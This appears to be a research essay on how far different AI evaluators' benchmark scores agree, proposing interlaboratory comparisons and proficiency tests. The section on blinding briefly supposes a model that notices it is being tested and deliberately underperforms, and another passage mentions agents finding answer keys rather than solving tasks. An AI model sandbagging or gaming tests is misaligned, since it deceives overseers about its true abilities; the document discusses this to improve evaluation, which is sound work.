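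The same algebra applies to evaluators as to judges. Anand's formula understates the problem for thresholds because it leaves out any bias that a judge applies equally to every system.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes noise that averages out within one design from the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. Only averaging over several designs reduces that effect. A comparison between evaluators provides several designs at once.

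### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The highest and lowest of a set-up's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up, and the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, according to their power analysis, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and a one-point improvement about 36.

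Most of this noise comes from tasks that a model solves only some of the time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer-use tasks five times and got identical scores on 48 of them. The standard deviation was 1.79 points, which is consistent with four identical runs and a fifth that solved two fewer tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, and half of its 32 test cases passed in some of the five runs and failed in others. Noise is greatest on small benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, found that almost 90% of scores varied by less than a point over three runs, but scores on a 100-question benchmark had standard deviations of up to 4.2 points. Noise of this size often leaves rankings mostly unchanged. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three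 runs, and only agents with similar scores swapped places.

Organizers planning a comparison can use the figures in Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which studied 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs each. For the median model, about 74% of the variance of a single attempt came from differences in problem difficulty and the other 26% from run-to-run noise. For estimating how the median model would do on new problems, even unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the error bar by only about 14%.

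Of these two sources, only run noise makes scores differ between evaluators who share a benchmark, and averaging five runs cuts its variance to a fifth. Abbas and colleagues recommend rerunning a benchmark until the run noise is small next to the differences between tasks. This rule saves money when one evaluator reports one score, but evaluators who followed it in a comparison would stop rerunning too early.

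### How much judges differ

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. Such changes mostly cancel out in a total score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that when a judge graded a full set of medical answers again, individual verdicts changed but the overall results were stable.

Differences between judges don't average out. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven LLMs score the same set of texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between the texts. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in the judges' strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in an MT-Bench score based on one judge.

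Anand found that judges agree far more when they pick the better of two answers than when they score each one, and the ceiling on reliability rises to about 0.99. But an AI system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair has to be judged in both orders. Pairwise judging is also awkward for a danger threshold, which needs an absolute score, unless the organizer compares every system with a fixed reference, such as a human expert's answer.

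### Three arms

To separate these sources, an organizer could have the same evaluators test the same model three times, with less freedom each time.

| Arm | What the organizer supplies | What evaluators choose | What the spread contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own method | Tasks, model, budget, purpose | Everything else | All the terms |
| Shared code | The above, plus harness, prompts, settings and grader | Their own computers and access to the model | Host, slips, run noise |
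| Shared transcripts | One set of model outputs | Parser, LLM judge or annotators | Grading |

The evaluators should complete the arms in this order and lock their results after each, because seeing the organizer's code first would give them a working prompt and a rough idea of the expected score, which could influence their own choice of method.

The own-method arm needs an exact measurand, or it will repeat the problem in the SQuAD exercise, where the UK and the US measured different quantities. The measurand might be "the highest success rate you can get in three weeks, with up to two million tokens per attempt". Without the limits on time and tokens, the comparison would partly measure evaluators' budgets. Abbas and colleagues used no elicitation in their library of benchmarks, for consistency, while accepting that a default prompt may suit some models better than others. Performance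 without elicitation would also be a legitimate measurand, but of little use for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

In the shared-code arm, the evaluators may access the model through different hosts or use one copy that the organizer runs. Using different hosts includes the variation that readers of published scores face, while using one copy isolates the evaluators' mistakes. A closed model usually has only one host anyway.

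For the shared transcripts, the organizer should remove the model's name and any earlier verdicts, which Japan's graders could see in 2025. Some transcripts should appear twice to measure each grader's repeatability. In Anand's study, a gateway that passed requests on to the judges had stored their earlier replies and returned an identical copy for 99.8% of the repeated requests, so the judges looked perfectly consistent. Evaluators would have to turn such storage off and log each reply's identifier.

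This arm can also exaggerate disagreement. For example, a parser that looks for a line beginning "ANSWER:" works on its owner's outputs but fails on transcripts in another format. Giving participants a few practice transcripts and time to adapt their parsers would prevent most of these failures.

### Eight evaluators, 200 tasks, five runs

Suppose eight evaluators complete all three arms on a benchmark of 200 tasks, with five runs per task, and get these invented scores.

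| Evaluator | Own method (%) | Shared code (%) | Shared transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| B | 55.4 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| C | 58.1 | 54.9 | 54.0 |
| D | 48.9 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| E | 61.2 | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| F | 54.3 | 55.3 | 57.4 |
| G | 47.0 | 56.7 | 54.3 |
| H | 55.3 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| Mean | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Variance | 21.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

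The organizer first removes run noise. For a model that succeeds 55% of the time, a single attempt has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25. If 26% of that is run noise, as for Zhou and colleagues' median model, the average of 1,000 attempts has a noise variance of 0.6 squared points, or a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Coding agents are noisier, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' results, would correspond to 1.1 points over 1,000 attempts. In a real comparison, the organizer would calculate the noise from the five runs.

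That leaves a between-evaluator variance of 21.1 for own methods and 1.1 for shared code. If the graders are perfectly consistent, nothing needs to be subtracted from the 2.0 for grading. (With a judge as inconsistent as the one in Grynets and colleagues' test, noise in the verdicts alone would have a standard deviation of 0.9 points over 1,000 transcripts.) The variance of 21.1 then divides into about 2.0 from grading, 1.1 from hosts and slips, and 18.0, or about 85% of the total, from prompts, scaffolds and other elicitation.

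The subtraction assumes that the sources are independent. If the teams with the best prompts also have the best graders, some of the 18.0 reflects general competence rather than elicitation. If the shared-code variance had been 15, the evaluators would need to look for bugs and faulty hosts before arguing about prompts.

The eight evaluators make 16,000 attempts in the two arms that run the model. The organizer could save almost a third of them by cutting the own-method arm from five runs per task to two. The standard deviation in that arm would rise only from 4.7 to 4.8, because results vary much more between evaluators than between runs. The shared-code arm needs repeated runs, because with a single run per task the noise variance would be 3.2, three times the effect that the organizer wants to measure.

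### How well eight evaluators can measure a spread

A standard deviation estimated from N results has a relative standard error of about

1 / √(2(N − 1))

This is 50% for three evaluators, 27% for eight and 16% for twenty. Reaching 10% would take 51 evaluators. Adding tasks or runs doesn't lower the percentage, because it doesn't add evaluators.

The formula is crude for small groups, and the exact 95% ranges are lopsided. With eight evaluators, a measured standard deviation of 4.7 points is consistent with a true value between 3.1 and 9.5. With three, the range would be 2.4 to 29, too wide to be useful. Eight evaluators are still enough to answer larger questions, such as whether results vary more when evaluators use their own methods than when they share code. The own-method variance is about 13 times the shared-code variance, and if the true spreads were equal, a ratio above 3.8 would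 occur by chance only 5% of the time.

The reproducibility limit (2.8 × s_R) is 13 points when evaluators use their own methods and 3.6 when they share code. If a developer's danger line is 60% and one evaluator, using its own method, reports 54%, a second evaluator would score the model at or above the line about 18% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the first score would have to be about 49%, or 11 points below the line. Because the spread is uncertain, the right margin could be anywhere from 7 to 22 points.

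With shared code the margin would be only three points, but that margin only guards against a second evaluator getting a different answer from the same procedure. If the shared prompts are poor, every evaluator will underestimate the model by the same amount, so the smaller margin alone is not a good reason for a regulator to require shared code.

### Poor elicitation pulls the average down

Errors in chemical measurement can go in either direction, so the average of many laboratories tends to be close to the truth, but most errors in a capability evaluation lower the score. A weak prompt, a failing tool, a token limit that is too low and a parser that misses correct answers all turn successes into failures. Singapore's parsing fault, Azure's ignored reasoning setting and the empty answers in HELM's official run all lowered scores in this way.

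Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how far an average could mislead. The coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of problems with the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate scaffold, R2E-Gym. If seven of eight evaluators had used R2E-Gym, the consensus would have been about 35%, and the one evaluator that had found out what the model could do would have looked like an extreme outlier.

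The same thing happens to a lesser degree in the invented example. With the average of 54.0 as the reference value and a target standard deviation of three points, E's score of 61.2 gets a z-score of +2.4, and G's 47.0 gets −2.3. Both are questionable, so the scheme would treat the best evaluator and the worst one the same way. If E's score is genuine and becomes the reference value, E gets zero, G gets −4.7, and A and D also fall below −3.

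A median or robust mean wouldn't help, because these methods protect against a few bad results, and here most results are too low. Giving more weight, as national institutes do, to evaluators that claim small uncertainties wouldn't help either, because an evaluator calculates its uncertainty mainly from reruns, and a bad prompt can give very consistent results.

Some errors do raise scores. An LLM judge may accept wrong answers, the model may have seen the tasks in training, or an agent may find the answer key instead of solving the task. In tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists malicious instructions, incompetence can also raise the score, as it apparently did for an agent working in Farsi in 2025. Such an error is as reassuring as one that lowers a capability score, because in both cases poor testing makes the model look safer than it is.

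### Better reference values

An organizer could use the highest score that holds up when checked. The other evaluators would regrade E's transcripts and look for leaked answers, then run E's code themselves. The rerun is necessary even if E made no mistakes, because the top score is partly luck. If eight evaluators had equally good methods and differed only by run noise of 0.8 points, the highest score would be about 1.1 points too high on average. The checked score is a lower bound on what the model can do as of that date, since someone may find a better prompt later. That suits a danger threshold, which concerns whether anyone could get the model to do something harmful.

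The organizer can replace the model with a script that looks up each task and returns a stored answer, correct for 120 of the 200 tasks, so the reference score is exactly 60%. An evaluator that reports 57% has a fault in its harness, and the organizer can see which answers it lost. The script should vary its wording and format, as models do. This comparison can't test elicitation, though, because the script gives the same answers whatever the prompt. It also suits agent tasks poorly, because a script can't react when a command returns something unexpected.

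The simplest stand-in does nothing. Grynets and colleagues apply this test to their own metrics, in a system where an AI translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An empty translation outscored the real agent on every headline metric they had published up to that point. One of the metrics compared the two programs' printed output, and many of the original programs printed nothing, so an empty translation matched them perfectly.

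An organizer could also train a model to a known ability. It might take an open-weight model that fails a set of tasks, train it to solve 60% of them, and see how much of that ability each evaluator can elicit. Unlike the script, this tests elicitation directly. But the organizer knows the ability only through its own tests, and a skill added by brief training may be easier or harder to elicit than one the model acquired naturally. An evaluator that does well on such a model has shown some skill at elicitation, though perhaps not the skill needed for a new frontier model.

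Human experts are the obvious reference for open-ended answers, which have no answer key, but they are often less consistent than the judges they would be checking. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), two LLM judges rating simulated counseling sessions had run-to-run reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.94. A single human expert's reliability was 0.20, and averaging over 15 experts raised it to 0.79. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found a reliability of only 0.27 among experts rating a chatbot's mental-health responses, with the worst disagreement on the highest-stakes items. The experts also disagreed systematically, because they held different views of what an AI should do. Averaging over more experts reduces random error, but here it would only produce a compromise between incompatible standards, so the organizer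 would have to choose a standard first.

The best plan is probably to check every evaluator's harness with a script before the comparison starts, then use the highest validated score as the reference value for the own-method arm. A specially trained model would be a useful experiment, but it is too untested to use for grading evaluators.

### Blinding evaluators, and models that notice tests

Disguised samples showed how clinical laboratories perform when they don't know they are being tested. An organizer could similarly send evaluators the model under a code name, so that they can't look up its published scores, though experienced staff might still recognize a well-known model from its style. It would be better to give each evaluator two code-named models that are secretly the same one. The difference between the two scores would include the effect of changes that staff make from one project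 to the next, which reruns of fixed code leave out. This design would double the cost, and evaluators would have to agree beforehand that they may be deceived in this way.

The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Suppose it solves 60% of tasks when it does not recognize a test and 40% when it does, either because it deliberately underperforms or because it puts in less effort. If it recognizes one evaluator's artificial-looking set-up in 30% of attempts and another's in 5%, it will score 54% with the first and 59% with the second. The organizer would see a five-point difference between the evaluators and might attribute it to prompting.

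Evaluators can mark every transcript in which the model mentions being tested and report the share next to the score. In the 2025 agent tests, some agents remarked that the tools were fake. The share is a minimum for how often the model suspects a test, since it can do so without saying so. Comparing the share across evaluators would still show whether one set-up looks much less realistic than the others. If the model recognized all the set-ups as tests equally often, the evaluators would agree on a score that doesn't describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

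### Agreement is not validity

Evaluators can agree because they have all measured the wrong thing. In the database project, one metric was whether PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the tables and other functions it refers to exist, and about 78% of the "ok" verdicts proved nothing. Many evaluators could have run this test and got the same acceptance rate. When Grynets and colleagues counted only the verdicts that had checked the references, a six-point difference between the agent and a reference translation shrank to less than half a point. Only a comparison with a real Oracle database showed whether the translations worked, and it confirmed that 108 of 216 were correct.

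Agreement can also be high because a test barely distinguishes between the things it rates. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an LLM judge twice rated the risk level of 57 responses to medical cases, a third of them from a human board and the rest from AI models, and gave the same rating 88% of the time. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.16. High agreement with a low kappa happens when nearly all the ratings fall in one category, as they did for the better model in Japan's 2025 grading. An organizer should include models or transcripts that span a wide range, as clinical programs must do with their samples.

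Other kinds of study are needed to show whether a benchmark score indicates danger. Doctors trust HbA1c because a large trial linked it to eye and kidney damage. The equivalent for a hacking benchmark would be evidence that models with higher scores give real attackers more help.

The results of such a study would still depend on the spread between evaluators. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of ten points, and a different evaluator scores each model, with the own-method spread of 4.7 points. A benchmark that tracked harm perfectly would then show a correlation of about 0.9. If the models were all close to the frontier, and their true scores had a standard deviation of only three points, the same benchmark would show a correlation of about 0.54, and researchers might reasonably conclude that it was a mediocre guide to harm.

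## Who could run a scheme, and what stands in the way

No standards body, metrology institute, government or researcher appears to have published a proposal to run interlaboratory comparisons or proficiency tests for AI evaluators. Several have published plans that come close, but most aim to make AI systems easier to measure and don't address how well different evaluators agree.

### The nearest proposals

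*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists measurement science as an open research area. It says that current approaches generally lack "standardisation, repeatability, and precision", and that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. In the invented comparison of eight evaluators, the margin was about 11 points.

In May 2026 China's market regulator and its economic planning commission issued a guideline on AI metrology, Xinhua reported in *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026). The guideline provides for reference datasets and new measurement standards, and aims to make AI performance measurable, comparable and traceable, according to Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设*. These are tools for measuring AI products, but reference datasets would also help anyone comparing evaluators.

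The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation is a possible source of projects. Its 2026 call for measurement comparisons, *关于征集 2026 年计量比对项目的通知*, lists AI among the industries the comparisons should serve. The city pays for one class of project. In another, the lead laboratory pays and may choose any field, so a laboratory could apparently propose a comparison of AI evaluators.

Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave (MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing*). An agreed method would make a collaborative study possible, but participants would still have to run the study to find out how closely their results agreed.

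The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, lists replication testing as one way an outside assessor can confirm a developer's results. Each replication could serve as a two-participant comparison if the assessor finalized its result before seeing the developer's.

The most detailed design, in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), is meant to rank models, not to compare the organizations that test them. It borrows from school and professional exams. The organizer keeps the tasks secret until the test starts, runs every model in one sealed environment and replaces a fixed share of the tasks each round. This should produce a fair ranking, but one organization does all the measuring, so nobody learns whether another would have got the same scores.

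### What accreditation would add

An organizer that wanted formal recognition would follow ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for proficiency testing providers. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17043:2023* lists the provider's main duties, which follow the steps of a chemistry round, from preparing and checking the samples to reporting the scores. The provider must also keep records and handle complaints and appeals.

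With a closed AI model, the proficiency testing provider would depend on the developer to check that the model had not changed. Appeals would matter more than they do in chemistry, because an evaluator whose result is far above the others may be better at elicitation. That evaluator would need a chance to submit its transcripts before its customers saw a bad grade.

Laboratories seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, and clause 7.7.2 requires them to compare their results with other laboratories' where suitable comparisons exist. TTLABS (2024), the accreditation body of Trinidad and Tobago, expects a laboratory to join a proficiency test if it can, and another kind of interlaboratory comparison if it can't. ILAC (2024), the international association of accreditation bodies, covers both kinds of comparison in one policy. Taking part in a proficiency test does not replace a laboratory's own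 quality control, according to IUPAC's *proficiency testing*, so an assessor can use the scores only as part of the evidence.

An AI evaluator could probably satisfy the clause today without comparing its results with anyone's, because no suitable comparison exists. Two or three evaluators could set one up cheaply by testing the same open-weight model on the same benchmark and exchanging sealed results. Chemists already use such small exchanges when no proficiency test is available, although they provide less information than a full round.

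On 18 May 2026 a Singapore minister announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test other companies' AI products, to start by the third quarter of the year (Singapore EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026)). Assessors will check each firm's testing services against published guidelines, along with its track record, finances and capacity, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The listed criteria don't include a blind test of the firm's results.

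Accreditation there lasts 12 months, so a blind test could become part of the renewal. It would also be easier to organize than a comparison on frontier models, because these firms mostly test applications such as customer-service chatbots. The foundation could build a chatbot with, say, 20 planted faults, which would give it a known reference value, and count how many each firm found.

### What current rules ask of evaluators

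Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires their evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its 2026 guidance. An evaluation has internal validity if the score reflects what the model did and not a fault in the test, and external validity if the result holds in real use.

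How strict the reproducibility requirement is depends on who has to reproduce the result. If a developer can meet it by rerunning its own code, it covers only repeatability. A stricter reading would require another organization to get a similar result by its own means, which almost no developer could show today. The EU could ask for a second evaluator's score, fixed before the developer's score is public, without setting up a full scheme.

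In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. This would solve some problems outsiders have had, such as not knowing which version of a model they were testing. But an evaluator with excellent access can still use a poor prompt or a faulty parser. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful.

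*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification based on "deep, secure access". The paper calls for auditors because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, so developers can't publish them. This makes the auditor's accuracy more important, because nobody else outside the developer can check the work. American clinical laboratories have to pass regular tests for a similar reason, as patients can't check their own results.

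### The Network, NIST and the EU AI Office

The Network is the strongest candidate for a first round. Eight of its ten members, all but Kenya and Canada, have run models in at least one joint exercise, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Eight evaluators are enough to tell whether results vary much more when each uses its own methods than when all use shared code.

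The Network's July 2026 guidance leaves out agent evaluations because they raise further problems, such as scaffold design. It also excludes attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Evaluators have the most choices in these areas and probably differ most there. AISI reported after the members' July meeting in Seoul that they plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents. They don't need to finish it before holding a comparison, since every evaluator uses its own method in the first arm. The results would show which choices the guidance most needs to cover.

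A bigger obstacle is the Network's habit of letting the institutes that lead an exercise also run the models and build the tools for analyzing the results. Adan and colleagues found this in all three exercises. A leader can serve as the pilot of a comparison, as national institutes do for the kilogram, but it should give its final results to another member before it sees anyone else's.

NIST has the longest experience with comparisons. It takes part in the kilogram rounds, and its predecessor ran a national survey of clinical laboratories in the 1970s. Its new AI program does the reverse of a comparison, with one evaluator testing many models. According to MeriTalk, the program has one track where developers can submit models and another where specialists in a field can submit private datasets and receive leading models' scores on them. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and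 public safety.

The second track might allow a small comparison without any change to the program. An evaluator could submit a benchmark it had written, test the same models itself and lock its scores before receiving NIST's. With several models, the two organizations could see whether the differences between their scores were constant or varied by model. NIST would have to agree, and would also have to disclose its prompts and settings for anyone to explain a gap.

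In the 2025 hacking tests, the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. It also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the law allows it to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It therefore has good reason to care about evaluators' accuracy, but it would be an awkward organizer because evaluators might try to make their results look better for a body that could hire them or reject their evidence. In the American clinical system, the government approves testing programs but professional bodies run them. The AI Office could recognize a comparison that somebody else organized.

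AI evaluation could copy the two levels used in metrology. The Network's institutes could first compare their results with one another. Those that found the same abilities by different methods could then set the reference values for a regular scheme that tests commercial evaluators. The first level needs only a pilot institute and a few months' work, while the second needs a permanent provider with staff and funding.

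### Tasks that are too dangerous to share

Evaluators keep many of their tasks on hacking and biological weapons secret. A published task might help someone do harm, and developers might train on it, which would spoil it as a test. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold such datasets. An organizer therefore can't send these tasks to eight evaluators in different countries.

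A scheme's organizer could send evaluators harmless tasks in the same format as the secret ones. For biology, these might be questions about failed experiments with ordinary laboratory bacteria. They would reveal differences in parsing, grading and scaffolds. However, models often refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones, and some evaluators are better than others at getting past refusals. Evaluators' results would therefore probably vary less on the harmless tasks than on the secret ones.

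The organizer could also keep the tasks secret and run each evaluator's software, including its prompts and scaffolds, on them in a sealed environment. But evaluators then couldn't read the transcripts, which is how the three institutes found the faults in their school arithmetic scores in 2024. The organizer could return a summary of each run, such as the number of outputs that hit the token limit, tool errors and answers that the parser couldn't read. This would help evaluators catch some faults, but not a badly worded prompt.

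Government institutes with security clearances could share the tasks among themselves. There might be only three, too few to measure the spread in their results precisely, but they could still find one another's mistakes.

Tasks also become less useful as they are reused. Testing a closed model sends every task to the developer's servers, so a careful organizer would have to assume that the developer's next model may have been trained on those tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* describes an ideal in which the organizer discards every task after one use, but concedes that writing enough good new tasks would be extremely demanding. Replacing a fixed share each round takes less work. Reused tasks do less harm in a comparison of evaluators than in a ranking of models, because every participant faces the same contamination. But they push scores towards the maximum, which makes differences in elicitation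 hard to see.

### Unequal access to the model

In the 2025 agent exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them. Adan and colleagues note that one can't tell from the records whether Kenya or Canada chose not to run models. They recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and enough computing power, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to publish separately. An interlaboratory comparison needs at least the access and computing power, because an institute that only grades others' outputs can join only the third arm.

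Evaluators also get different kinds of access. In the earlier example, a model scored 60% on hacking tasks without the developer's filters and 48% with them. If four of eight otherwise perfect evaluators tested the model without the filters, the difference in access alone would give the eight scores a standard deviation of 6.4 points. That is more than the 4.7 points in the invented comparison when evaluators used their own methods.

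The organizer could negotiate one agreement with the developer that gives every participant the same model version and settings. This would also protect the evaluators. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill for its next test has a reason not to report the most alarming score, and a joint agreement would make it harder for the developer to punish one participant. The developer could still recognize some participants by their prompts, because it sees every request. Participants could avoid this by running an open-weight model themselves, but the strongest models are often closed.

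### Models change faster than rounds

The first kilogram comparison took a year, and an AI developer may replace the model before a round that long ends. A round could instead take a little over two months, with three weeks for evaluators' own methods, two for the shared code and transcripts, and a month for preparation and reporting.

Even then, the results would often describe a model that few people still used. That matters less than it seems, because the purpose is to learn about evaluators, whose staff and software change more slowly than the models do. The spread in evaluators' results on an older model is still some guide to the spread on a newer one, though it is probably too low. Hosts have had more trouble with new models than with established ones, and evaluators need time to learn which prompts suit a new model. An organizer could check this by including one old and one new model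 in the same round.

### The cost of agent runs

Agent tasks can take hours and millions of tokens. If one attempt cost $50 (an invented figure), eight evaluators making 1,000 attempts each would spend $400,000 on the first arm alone. The Network's guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and France's institute suggests starting with light tests to see whether they show anything worth pursuing.

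For the own-method arm, a light version would be good enough. If the evaluators all ran the same 50 tasks twice instead of 200 tasks five times, the bill would fall to $40,000. Run noise would rise from a standard deviation of 0.8 points to 2.5, but the spread of the evaluators' scores would grow only from 4.7 points to about 5.2. (This ignores evaluators' troubles with particular tasks, which also weigh more when there are fewer tasks.)

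The shared-code arm needs repeated runs, so an organizer short of money should use cheap question-and-answer tasks for that arm or leave it out. Staff time may cost more than running the model. If eight evaluators each assign two engineers for three weeks, the total is almost a year of one person's work.

### Too few evaluators to hide

Proficiency schemes hide laboratories' names behind code numbers, but this would hardly work with only eight AI evaluators. The organizer has to record each participant's harness, scaffold and host to explain differences in results, and a reader who learns that one participant used Moonshot would guess that it was Singapore. According to UK AISI, the Network's members recommend report templates. These would make the records easier to compare, but would also make the participants easier to recognize.

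National metrology institutes publish their results under their own names, and government AI institutes could do the same. Commercial evaluators are more likely to object, since they might lose contracts over a bad score. For them, the organizer could publish the overall spread and its causes and send each firm its own score privately. A firm seeking accreditation could then show its score to the assessor, as clinical and chemical laboratories do. Customers would learn less than they would from a public ranking, but firms that would refuse to be ranked publicly might join.

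### The temptation to copy

Evaluators who know that their scores will be compared are safest doing what everyone else does. Some copying is useful. The Network recommends established frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because evaluators who write their own software make more mistakes. But if all eight used Inspect with its default settings, the comparison could not reveal a fault in Inspect.

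Scoring evaluators by their distance from the average would give the best evaluator a reason to drop its better method. Using the highest validated score as the reference value removes that incentive. Even after participants agree on a standard protocol, the organizer should have them also run the evaluation with their own methods in every round, because only then can they discover what the protocol is missing.

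A scheme can lose local knowledge in the same way. In the 2025 agent exercise, LLM judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes best placed to notice this had the least control over the judges. A scheme that required one judge for all languages would repeat the problem. The organizer could let each institute choose its own judge, as long as it checked the judge against human graders on the same set of transcripts.

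An organizer could also plant a fault in the shared code, such as a parser that rejects numbers containing commas, to test whether participants check the code they copy. Participants would agree beforehand that some rounds might contain a fault. If six of eight reported a score without noticing it, their close agreement on the other rounds would deserve less trust.
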